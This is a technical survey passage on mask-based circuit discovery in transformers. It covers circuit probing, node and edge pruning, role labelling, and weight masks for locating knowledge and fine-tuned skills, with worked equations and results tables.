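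A subnetwork that performs a task well may be a poor guide to the full model. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a small model to translate English into Japanese. In its training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects. On new sentences where such a phrase modified an indirect object, the full model got 47.0% exactly right and a subnetwork got 91.4%. The mask was trained on other sentences of the new type, so it could select weights that handle them. The full model contains those weights too, but often gives a different answer.

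### Circuit probing

In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) start from the narrower hypothesis that one block of the network computes one *intermediate variable*. For instance, to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model presumably has to determine that the subject is plural. If some neurons in an attention or MLP block compute this, their combined output should point in one direction for singular subjects and another for plural ones.

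The method puts a gate on every neuron of the block and trains the gates by continuous sparsification. The loss takes no account of the model's next-token prediction. It depends only on what the masked block adds to the residual stream. Let $y_i$ be the value of the variable in example $i$ (singular or plural), $s_{ij}$ the cosine similarity between the block's outputs on examples $i$ and $j$, $b$ the batch size, and $m_n$ the gates. The *soft nearest neighbours loss* with its sparsity penalty is then, in essence,

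$$-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{s_{ik}}} \;+\; \lambda\sum_n m_n.$$

The fraction is the share of an example's total similarity to the other examples that comes from those with the same value. Suppose there are two singular and two plural sentences. If all four outputs point the same way, each fraction is 1/3. If the singular outputs point one way and the plural outputs the opposite way, each fraction rises to $e/(e + 2e^{-1})$, or about 0.79.

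After training, Lepori and colleagues run two tests. In the first, they pick one output vector at random for each value of the variable and classify held-out outputs by the nearest of these vectors. In the second, they invert the mask, which removes the circuit but leaves the rest of the model intact, and see how this affects the model's answers.

They began with a one-layer transformer that computes $a^2 - b^2$ modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). The model could square both inputs and subtract, or multiply $a+b$ by $a-b$. The first test gave 99% accuracy for each square and 1% for the sum and the difference. Removing the circuit for $a^2$ cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 0.8%. The penalty had closed every gate for $a+b$ and $a-b$. However, the circuits for the squares were large, at about 53% of the parameters, and removing half a block at random might do similar damage.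 A separate method provides better evidence by editing the supposed variable inside the network and checking whether the answer changes to match. It succeeded at least 98% of the time for the squares and 1% of the time for the sum and the difference.

A second model performed two arithmetic tasks that share one variable, while each also needs a variable of its own. Lepori and colleagues removed the circuits found for these variables:

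| Circuit removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable (mask trained on task 1) | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Task 1's own variable | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Task 2's own variable | 48% | 4.8% |

The separation is partial, since removing one task's own variable also heavily damages the other task. The circuits for the two tasks' own variables were mostly distinct in one weight matrix of the block but overlapped almost completely in the other, so the ablation covered only the first.

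The third experiment followed a model learning $a^2 + b$ modulo 113. The model memorized its training examples early but did not reach near-perfect accuracy on new ones until epoch 17,500. Circuit probing recovered $a^2$ with over 90% accuracy before epoch 10,000, so the circuit formed well before the model could answer new examples accurately. As a control, Lepori and colleagues looked for $b^2$, which the task does not need. Linear and nonlinear probes found it with 100% accuracy, because it follows directly from the identity of $b$. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, compared with about 50% for a method that recognizes only the input number. Yet removing the "circuit" for $b^2$ destroyed the model's performance too. A damaging ablation therefore supports the hypothesis only if the circuit has passed the first test.

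The realistic case was GPT-2 small, where the mask was trained on 2,000 sentence openings with one distracting noun, such as "cabinet" above. Removing the circuit in layer 6's attention block made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", and between "themselves" and "herself" or "himself", including in sentences with two distracting nouns. Removing the same number of random neurons from the rest of the block did not have this effect. The arithmetic experiments lacked this control. In GPT-2 medium, the method found a circuit for the pronouns but none for the verbs. Several blocks there may redundantly compute whether the subject is singular or plural, so that no single block's circuit is necessary. Lepori and colleagues therefore treat the method as able to show that a computation exists, but not that it is absent.

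Masks can also be trained to optimize the effect of ablation. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), an active gate removes an attention head. The prompts contain a distractor that pulls the model away from the right answer, and the loss rewards removals that restore the right answer's lead. The number of heads to remove was set at 80, based on held-out tests, to balance recovered answers against harm to clean prompts. This search finds heads that interfere with the task, which a search for a sufficient circuit would leave out.

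### Blocks, heads and neurons in one mask

In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) return to searching for a circuit sufficient for a behaviour, but gate several levels of the network at once. They put hard concrete gates on attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads, and the neurons inside both kinds of block. A closed gate replaces the node's output with its output on a counterfactual input. Closing a block also closes everything inside it.

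GPT-2 small then has 55,465 gates, nearly all of them on neurons. In a plain count of open gates, a whole MLP block would count the same as one of its 3,072 hidden neurons. Haider and colleagues therefore compute and normalize the penalty separately for each level, then combine the levels under a single coefficient. The loss also includes a KL divergence term, which keeps the circuit's output close to the full model's, and a margin term, which penalizes the circuit when the right answer does not lead the wrong one by a set amount. After training, a gate stays open if a random draw from it is more likely to be non-zero than zero. This rule is lenient because a gate whose value usually stays just above zero counts as fully open.

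They compared the method with Edge Pruning on three tasks: IOI, gendered pronouns ("So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" should continue with "he"), and greater-than ("The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 43).

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Edges removed | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | node masks | 76.4% | 50% | 93.7% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
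| | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| Pronouns | node masks | 77.8% | 75% | 94.7% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Greater-than | node masks | 93.8% | 50% | 99.2% | 0.048 | 99.2% |
| | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 | 97.0% |

The node masks keep far fewer components than Edge Pruning does. For greater-than, they keep nine of the 144 heads and remove layers 2 to 5 entirely. This comparison favours the node masks, because Edge Pruning removes a component only when it removes all of that component's edges. On IOI and pronouns, the node circuits match the full model's predictions much less closely than Edge Pruning's circuits do, though they get about as many answers right.

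The clearest advantage of node masks is that they need less time and memory. In Haider and colleagues' comparison, they took under 6 minutes and 6.3 GB of memory, while Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and 33 GB. Putting gates on the edges between individual neurons would be impractical, because 55,000 nodes form more than a billion pairs. The method also ran on Llama 3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using one 40 GB graphics card. On a smaller Llama model, five training runs with different random seeds kept mostly the same heads for IOI.

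### Learning what a node does

Researchers who train a mask over nodes normally leave the question of what each node does for later. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) learns a rough classification of each node's role along with the mask. Each attention head or MLP neuron has three coefficients that should add up to 1. These are the probabilities that the node is unimportant ($c_u$), that it only passes information on ($c_p$), and that it transforms its input ($c_f$). A node belongs to the circuit if $c_p + c_f$ exceeds $c_u$.

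To tell passing on from transforming, Zheng and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens, first in the node's input $X$ and then in its output $Y$. The relative change is

$$\text{FI} = \frac{\lVert \text{Sim}(X) - \text{Sim}(Y)\rVert}{\lVert \text{Sim}(X)\rVert},$$

and the loss for each node in the circuit is $-c_f\,\text{FI} - c_p/\text{FI}$. Since a larger coefficient earns a larger reward, this loss favours the transforming label when FI is above 1 and the passing label when it is below 1.

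The measure suits attention heads better than neurons. A neuron outputs a single number per token, and the cosine similarity of two numbers is always 1 or −1. If the tokens in its input have pairwise similarities of 0.3, FI is at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, whatever the neuron computes, so the loss will favour classifying the neuron as a transforming node.

Training starts with a warm-up on the circuit alone, using the KL divergence and the error on the right answer, and then alternates between finding the circuit and labelling it. Zheng and colleagues tested the alternation on an acronym task, in which GPT-2 has to supply the last letter of a three-letter abbreviation. Removing the circuit found by alternating lowered accuracy by 97.5%, while removing the one found by finishing the search before starting on the labels lowered it by only 4.3%.

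All these scores measure necessity, meaning how much the model loses without the circuit, not whether the circuit can do the task alone. A node-level version of Edge Pruning scored 0% by this measure, but it optimizes for sufficiency, and a sufficient circuit need not be complete. The random baseline, also at 0%, is a weak control because GPT-2 has 144 heads and tens of thousands of MLP neurons, so a random set of 60 nodes will usually contain no heads.

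S3martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in an acronym circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. It labelled a head that copies information from the previous token as passing and a head that writes the final letter as transforming, matching the manual analysis. The other two recovered heads can play either role, depending on the intervention, and S3martCirc gave each a single label.

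### What a node mask leaves out

None of these masks shows which of the remaining nodes use each other's output. In the toy network with one head and one MLP, gates on those two nodes allow only four masks. If both nodes stay on, the head may be feeding the MLP, or the two may be contributing to the output separately, but the mask is the same for both mechanisms. A node gate also can't keep a head's useful effect on one later component while blocking its irrelevant effect on another.

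Haider and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one of their follow-up experiments indicates its size. They took finished node circuits, in which every remaining node could still send its output to every later one, and pruned the edges as well. On IOI, the share of the model's edges still in place fell from 6.6% to 2.9%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 96.1%, so more than half of the edges left by the node mask were nearly dispensable. On the pronoun task, pruning removed three quarters of the edges left by the node mask, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 97.6%.

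## Masking the edges between components

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) puts a gate on every edge. In the toy network, it can close the path from the head to the MLP while leaving the path from the head to the output open. This extra precision makes the method harder to implement, because an ordinary transformer has no place to put such a gate.

### Why the residual stream has to be separated

An ordinary residual stream keeps a single running total at each token position. If the toy network's edge from head to MLP is off, the MLP must receive $e + \tilde a$, but the output node must still receive $e + a + m$. A single running total can't provide both.

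Edge Pruning therefore stores every component's output separately and adds the outputs up anew at each input to a component. Bhaskar and colleagues call this a *disentangled residual stream*. The idea comes from earlier research, including *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), which trained small transformers that convert exactly into Python programs. In those models, each component appends its output to the stream in its own block of coordinates, so the outputs never mix. Friedman and colleagues trained new models with this constraint, while Edge Pruning rearranges an existing model without changing its weights. With every gate open, the stored outputs add up to the ordinary stream, so the predictions stay the same.

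Number the components in the order in which they run, with 0 for the embedding, and write $y_j$ and $\tilde y_j$ for component $j$'s outputs on the real and counterfactual prompts. Let $U_i$ be the set of components whose outputs can enter component $i$. The gated input shown earlier for the toy MLP, with its terms rearranged, then takes the general form

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \in U_i} \tilde y_j \;+\; \sum_{j \in U_i} z_{ji}\,(y_j - \tilde y_j)\Big).$$

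Suppose that each vector in the toy network is a single number, and that the head outputs 2 on the Mary prompt and −1 on the counterfactual. If the gate from head to MLP is at 0.3, the MLP receives

$$-1 + 0.3 \times \big(2 - (-1)\big) = -0.1$$

from the head. If the embedding is 1 on both prompts, the MLP's total input is 0.9. Meanwhile the output node, whose own gate on the head is fully open, receives the full 2. An ordinary stream would hold only the sum 3 at this point, with no record of how much of it came from the head.

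In the equation, raising the gate by a small amount changes the MLP's input by that amount times $y_j - \tilde y_j$, which is 3 in the example. The gate's gradient is therefore this difference multiplied by the slope of the loss at the MLP's input. Edge attribution patching scores edges with a product of the same form, but computes it once, with the whole model intact. Edge Pruning recomputes the product at every step, with all the other gates at their current values. If a component gives the same output on both prompts, the difference is zero, and only the sparsity term can move the gate.

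### Queries, keys and values

An attention head uses its input to compute a query, a key and a value at each token position. It compares each position's query with the keys of that position and the earlier ones to set how much attention each receives, then adds up their values, weighted by that attention. A head could use one component's output to find the right position and another component's output to determine what to copy from there.

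Edge Pruning follows Conmy and colleagues in splitting each attention head into four nodes. The query, key and value nodes each have their own incoming edges, and the output node has the outgoing edges. An earlier component can therefore have up to three edges into the same head, and the finished circuit shows whether that component influences where the head attends or what the head copies.

This split accounts for most of the edges in a model. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, each query, key or value can receive input from the embedding and from 13 outputs in each of the 11 earlier layers, for a total of 144 sources. The layer has 36 such inputs, which makes 5,184 edges. The whole model has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 end at a query, key or value. Without the split, it would have 11,611.

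As Haider and colleagues point out, the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give counts for Pythia, a family of open language models, with each head as a single node:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 8 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 12 | 11,467 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 16 | 80,581 |
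| Pythia-1b | 16 | 8 | 10,009 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 24 | 16 | 80,581 |

Pythia-410m has 2.6 times as many heads and MLPs as Pythia-160m, and seven times as many edges. The number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads rather than the number of parameters, so Pythia-1b has far fewer edges than Pythia-410m. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately and leaving out edges from the embedding gives exactly the 3,872,820 edges that Bhaskar and colleagues report.

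Memory use also grows, although the number of stored outputs rises only in proportion to the number of components. By the end of GPT-2 small, the model stores 157 vectors per token instead of the usual one, and the counterfactual prompt needs another 157. The model must also compute 36 different mixtures of these vectors as input to each attention layer. Haider and colleagues found that Edge Pruning needed 33 GB on GPT-2 small, while DiscoGP needed 17.6 GB. They attribute DiscoGP's lower memory use to its lack of a counterfactual stream, since it replaces removed parts with zeros.

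### Training and node gates

A training step in Edge Pruning goes as follows.

1. Run the frozen model on the counterfactual prompts and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the real prompts to get the predictions that the circuit should match.
3. Draw a value for every gate from its hard concrete distribution.
4. Run the gated model on the real prompts from the first layer to the last, mixing the stored outputs at each input by the equation above.
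5. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, add the sparsity term, and update the gates' parameters.

Bhaskar and colleagues first tried this with edge gates alone, but training had difficulty reaching high sparsity and left too many edges open. They then gave each node a gate of its own and multiplied the two:

$$\text{effective gate from } j \text{ to } i = z_{ji} \times z_j.$$

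An edge gate of 0.9 and a node gate of 0.2 multiply to give an effective gate of 0.18. When the node gate $z_j$ reaches zero, every edge leaving node $j$ closes, whatever its own gate is. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the queries, keys and values of later heads, 12 to MLPs, and one to the output. With edge gates alone, removing the head means lowering 409 separate parameters, each through its own small gradient. The node gate's gradient is the sum of the gradients on all the effective gates it controls, each weighted by its edge gate, so one parameter can remove the whole head.

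Node gates can only remove edges from the set that the edge gates keep, so the result is still an edge circuit. A surviving head may send its output to two later components and not to the other 407.

### From gates to a circuit

After training, Bhaskar and colleagues search for a threshold at which the fraction of gates kept equals the average gate value. For example, if five gates have values of 0.90, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10, their average is 0.40, so two of the five should stay. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.45 keeps two, whereas a fixed threshold of 0.5 would keep only one. On GPT-2 small, the thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants an exact circuit size can instead choose the threshold that produces it.

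This procedure does not guarantee a connected circuit. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) applies Edge Pruning with a threshold chosen for 98% sparsity, and notes that rounding does not force a path from the start of the residual stream to its end. In the toy network, the rounded mask might keep the edge from the MLP to the output but neither of the edges into the MLP, leaving an edge with no path from the input. When Haider and colleagues converted edge circuits into node counts, they traced backwards from the output and dropped whatever they could not reach.

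A test also has to run the circuit with exactly the edges it contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this strict test with a looser one that opens all outgoing edges of any node with at least one edge in the circuit. On their copying task, in which a Pythia model repeats a token from earlier in the prompt, the looser test raised a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Their circuits came from ACDC, but testing any edge circuit as a set of nodes can inflate its accuracy in the same way.

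### The cost of a run

The length of a run depends mainly on the number of training steps, so using more data adds little time. With the steps held fixed, Bhaskar and colleagues' runs on IOI in GPT-2 small took 2,756 seconds with 200 training examples and 3,042 seconds with 100,000. The circuit's KL divergence was 0.25 with the smaller dataset and 0.20 with the larger one.

Starting from attribution scores can shorten a run. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, ranked the edges by attribution patching, masked the lowest-scoring ones, and used the scores to set the gates' starting parameters. At 94% sparsity on IOI, this cut the run from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds. The KL divergence stayed at 0.19, and accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.9%. They tested only IOI, on GPT-2 small. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared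 Task* (2025) describes a similar method by Mondorf and colleagues, who set the gates' starting parameters using a refined version of attribution patching.

Filtering edges before training can permanently remove ones the circuit needs, whereas a gate that a warm start sets low can still open. In the OR network of Chen and colleagues, for example, attribution patching gave neither head a useful score, so a strict filter could discard both. Gu and colleagues set a very lenient cut-off for this reason. Their circuit kept the S-inhibition heads, which stop GPT-2 from copying the repeated name in IOI. Attribution patching alone missed these heads at high sparsity.

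### Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues first tested Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small and on two small transformers compiled from known programs. They then applied it to a version of CodeLlama-13B fine-tuned to follow instructions, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They wanted to know whether the model solves a task by the same mechanism when a prompt states the task in words (*instruction prompting*) as when it gives solved examples instead (*few-shot prompting*).

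The task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", which is False. The task comes from BBH, a set of hard problems for language models. BBH has only 250 of these expressions, so Bhaskar and colleagues generated their own, with three to six literals each and brackets nested at most three deep. They used 3,840 expressions for training, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing. The instruction prompt was a request to evaluate the expression as True or False, and the few-shot prompt had three solved expressions before the one to evaluate.

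They trained one mask for each kind of prompt and tested each resulting circuit on both kinds. They also tested the edges the two circuits share. Agreement here is the percentage of test examples on which a circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
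| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Each circuit comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt, using less than 0.04% of the edges. The circuits match the model less closely than the accuracies suggest. The instruction circuit loses only 2.75 points but disagrees with the model on 10% of the examples. If both always answer True or False, the circuit is wrong and the model right on about 6.4% of the examples, and the reverse is true on about 3.6%.

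Each run used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours and 600 GB of system memory. Bhaskar and colleagues had to split the model across the GPUs and recompute some intermediate results to save memory. They also added a separate sparsity target for the node gates, because doing so had led to higher sparsity in trial runs on smaller Llama models.

They interpreted only two heads in the few-shot circuit, head 16 in layer 8 and head 24 in layer 10. In an expression like "True or False", the earlier head attends from "or" back to "True". The later head attends from "False" back to "or", and the circuit has an edge from the earlier head into its value input. The later head can therefore copy the information about "True" that the earlier head moved to "or". This would make the operator and both operands available at "False", so the pair could compute the value of the expression.

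The attention pattern stays the same when the left operand is a long bracketed expression whose value the model may not have computed yet. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the model predicts this value, moves on to the next operation, and checks the prediction later, which would let it do sequential steps in parallel. They did not intervene on the heads to test this. The rest of the circuit's 1,464 edges remain unexplained.

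### What the shared edges show

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit and 44.6% of the few-shot circuit. Two random sets of edges of these sizes would share 0.4 edges on average. However, circuits for different tasks could easily exceed that average, because any two tasks that require reading a prompt and producing a word may use some of the same edges.

A more useful baseline is the overlap between two circuits found with the same kind of prompts. The *intersection over union* of two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them, and it is 0.35 for the two CodeLlama circuits. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 different random seeds, circuits for the same task usually scored between 0.5 and 0.7. They report no repeated runs for CodeLlama-13B, so it is unclear how much of the difference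 between its two circuits comes from the prompts and how much from the randomness of training.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that such differences can be misleading. They ran ACDC repeatedly on the copying task, with tokens that were either common or rare in the training data. Circuits for the same frequency range had an average intersection over union between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the model. Circuits for different ranges overlapped slightly less, but this isn't good evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words, because the edges found for only one range helped copying in general. When they added these edges to the ones shared by all ranges, accuracy on the other ranges rose by 81% to 97% as much as on the range itself.

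The CodeLlama results allow a similar check, since each circuit consists of the shared edges plus some of its own. Adding the instruction circuit's other 388 edges to the shared ones raises accuracy by 6.75 points on instruction prompts and 6.25 on few-shot prompts, so these edges are useful for both. Adding the few-shot circuit's other 811 edges raises accuracy by 19 points on few-shot prompts but only 3.25 on instruction prompts. These 811 edges close 90% of the accuracy gap between the shared edges and the full model on few-shot prompts and only 34% on instruction prompts, so the larger gap on few-shot prompts doesn't explain the difference. Part of the few-shot circuit therefore seems to be specific to prompts with solved examples.

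The search may also have missed the edges that identify the task, where the two kinds of prompt differ most. If a counterfactual changes only the expression, the instruction or solved examples stay the same. A component that extracts the task from them would then give much the same output on the original and counterfactual prompts, so the circuit would receive that output even with the component's edges off. The search would still find the edges that evaluate the expression.

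In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked directly at how models identify the task, using about 50 simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They recorded each attention head's average output on prompts containing either instructions or solved examples, inserted it into prompts with no useful description of the task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The 20 most effective heads for instructions and the 20 most effective for solved examples had seven heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B.

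These results are compatible with a large overlap in CodeLlama-13B, because a model could identify the task through mostly different heads and then carry it out through many of the same edges. The Edge Pruning study supports the idea that the task is carried out through shared edges, for one task in one model, but it doesn't show whether the heads that identify the task differ.

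## Masking individual weights to locate knowledge and skills

An edge mask shows which components exchange information, but it leaves the inside of each component untouched. A weight mask works inside the components. If a neuron takes inputs $x_j$ through weights $w_j$, the masked neuron computes the sum

$$\sum_j m_j\,w_j\,x_j,$$

so closing the gate $m_j$ sets one weight to zero and drops one term. Two tasks may use the same neuron through different weights, and a weight mask can separate them where a neuron mask can't.

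A mask over individual weights needs a gate for each one, which means about 85 million gates for the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Unlike an activation, a weight is the same on every prompt, so it has no counterfactual value to substitute, and closing its gate normally means setting it to zero.

Weight masks reveal little about the connections between components. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a mask disconnects a component only if it removes all of the component's weights. A mask could remove 99% of the weights in the toy network's head, and the head would still read the embedding and feed both the MLP and the output.

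### Do networks reuse their parts?

A network that must do the same calculation in two places could learn it once and reuse it, or learn it twice. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used weight masks to test which happens. They trained small networks to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. These included a feedforward network and an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on $a+b$ alone, and also ran each network with that mask inverted.

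| Network | Weights kept | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | mask for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | all the others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | mask for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | all the others | 2% | 100% |

The failure of the $a+b$ mask on $c+d$ is weak evidence that the networks add the two pairs separately, because computing $a+b$ doesn't require the weights that read $c$ and $d$. The inverted masks, which remove the weights for $a+b$, provide stronger evidence. If both sums used the same hidden weights, removing those weights would also break $c+d$. But performance on $c+d$ hardly dropped, so the networks had learned addition separately for each pair.

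Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers into the same format and send them to the same place. An ordinary network has to do this with the same weights that transform the data. In another experiment, the network used the same inputs and outputs for both addition and multiplication. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between. Sharing seems to depend more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

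Csordás and colleagues also tested networks on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must turn into actions ("JUMP JUMP"). After training networks on every kind of command, they trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appears only on its own, while other verbs still appear in combinations. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the JUMP action. They conclude that the networks rely on weights for particular combinations instead of general rules. However, the sparsity penalty removes any weights that aren't needed for the mask's training examples. Handling "jump" on its own may take fewer weights than applying a general rule, so the mask could have removed weights that the full network uses for every command.

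Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, object that this study never looked for the subroutines themselves, such as a general "repeat" operation. They looked for subroutines in networks trained on rules with two parts. In one task, a network sees four images of shapes and must pick the odd one out. In the other three, one shape is inside another and touches it. Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on a version of the task in which only "inside" matters, then used two test sets. In one, the odd image breaks only the "inside" part of the rule, and in the other it breaks only the "contact" part. If the network computes the two parts in separate subnetworks, the subnetwork selected by the mask should do well on the "inside" test and badly on the "contact" test. With that subnetwork removed, the full network should do badly on "inside" and well on "contact".

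The results varied by task. ResNet50 networks trained on a rule that combined "inside" with the number of shapes showed the expected pattern for both parts. BERT-Small also showed it on rules about grammatical agreement, more consistently when training started from pretrained weights. When the rule combined number with contact, the pattern was clear for contact but not for number. For "inside" and "contact", the effects of removal did not differ significantly from those in untrained networks.

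In two of the three trained number-and-contact networks, the contact masks kept 31% to 42% of the weights that had gates, while the number masks kept at most 2.5%. Lepori and colleagues describe the contact subroutine as small and modular, but their counts don't support "small". Removing a subnetwork can therefore affect one part of a task selectively even when the subnetwork is large.

They also repeated the search three times in one network trained on "inside" and number. In every layer, the three masks for "inside" had an intersection over union of at least 0.96. For number, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. The masks for the two different subroutines overlapped even less in each layer, which supports the claim that this network computes them separately. But researchers have to name the subroutines in advance, so the method can't find a division into subroutines that nobody has thought of.

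### Removing chosen facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for weights whose removal makes GPT-2 lose a chosen set of facts and nothing else. The facts are simple relations, such as "A house is a building", and the model has to supply the last word. Here an open gate marks a weight for removal, and the model runs on the remaining weights. Let $p$ be the full model's predictions, $p_{\text{rest}}$ the predictions without the marked weights, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The loss is

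$$\lambda_1 \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{target facts}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{other facts}} + \lambda_3 \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{rest}})}_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda_4\,\overline{\sigma(\theta)},$$

where the last term is the average probability that a weight is marked. The first term pushes the model towards having no idea how a target sentence ends. The second and third keep its other predictions as they were.

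Bayazit and colleagues showed why these restraints are needed by dropping the term for other facts. The mask then suppressed the target facts far more strongly, but it also raised the model's perplexity on other facts by about 1,700. Perplexity measures uncertainty, and a value of 100 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words.

The gates covered only the upper half of the model's layers. Averaged over seven sets of 11 to 19 facts from WordNet, a dictionary database, the results for GPT-2 small were:

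| Removed | Share of gated weights | Perplexity, target facts | Perplexity, other facts | Perplexity, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned weight mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Learned neuron mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |

The weight mask is effective and selective. The neuron mask damages other facts more, possibly because many neurons contribute to more than one fact. Weight masks gave similar results on three of the fact sets in larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

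A model that has lost a fact should fail on it however the sentence is worded. On 20 phrasings that the mask had not been trained on, removing the weights raised the perplexity of the target facts by about 490 to 920, depending on the set. Bayazit and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model lost the facts. But GPT-2 small's average perplexity on the target facts with these phrasings was already about 3,200, so the relative increase was modest. With the original wording, perplexity more than quadrupled.

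They also removed a subnetwork for facts relevant to 363 questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test, and then trained the model to answer such questions. When they trained only a new output layer, accuracy on the 363 questions was 14.4 points lower than with the full model, compared with 3.2 points lower after random removal. When they fine-tuned all the weights, accuracy was only 3.6 points lower. Because more weights could change, the model may have relearned the facts or found another way to answer the questions.

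Repeated searches for the same facts found mostly different weights. Masks from different random seeds had an intersection over union of only 3–4%, compared with about 0.6% for random masks of the same size. In the three fact sets used for this comparison, removing the weights selected by one mask raised the target facts' perplexity by 379 on average. Removing the weights selected by any of three masks raised it by 1,984, but also raised other facts' perplexity by 45. Removing only the weights common to all three masks raised the target facts' perplexity by 8.

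### Grafting a fine-tuned skill

Fine-tuning offers a better replacement value than zero. Every fine-tuned weight also has a pretrained value, from before the model learned the task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, use a mask to choose between the two:

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + m \odot (\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

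The symbol $\odot$ means that the multiplication is done weight by weight. An open gate gives a weight its fine-tuned value, and a closed gate returns it to its pretrained value. The result is a pretrained model with a few fine-tuned weights *grafted* onto it.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. To find a graft, they started with the weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then adjusted the selection in 100 gradient steps to lower the task loss. The final masks kept the fine-tuned values of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model. In the runs with more training data, the grafted models still had at least 95% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Models grafted with the same number of weights, chosen only by how much fine-tuning had changed them, did much worse.

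The 95% figure is slightly generous because it doesn't account for guessing. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the graft preserved roughly 91% of the gain over guessing. The two models also gave different answers on about 11% of the examples, but the graft was much less overconfident when it was wrong.

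Whether a small graft exists depends on how the model was fine-tuned. Panigrahi and colleagues found good grafts after training with plain gradient descent, but not after training on a single task with AdamW, the more common optimizer. Adding a penalty on the total change in the weights made sparse grafts possible with AdamW too. The same skill can be concentrated in a few weights in one model and spread across many in another, so a successful graft describes one training run and not the task in general.

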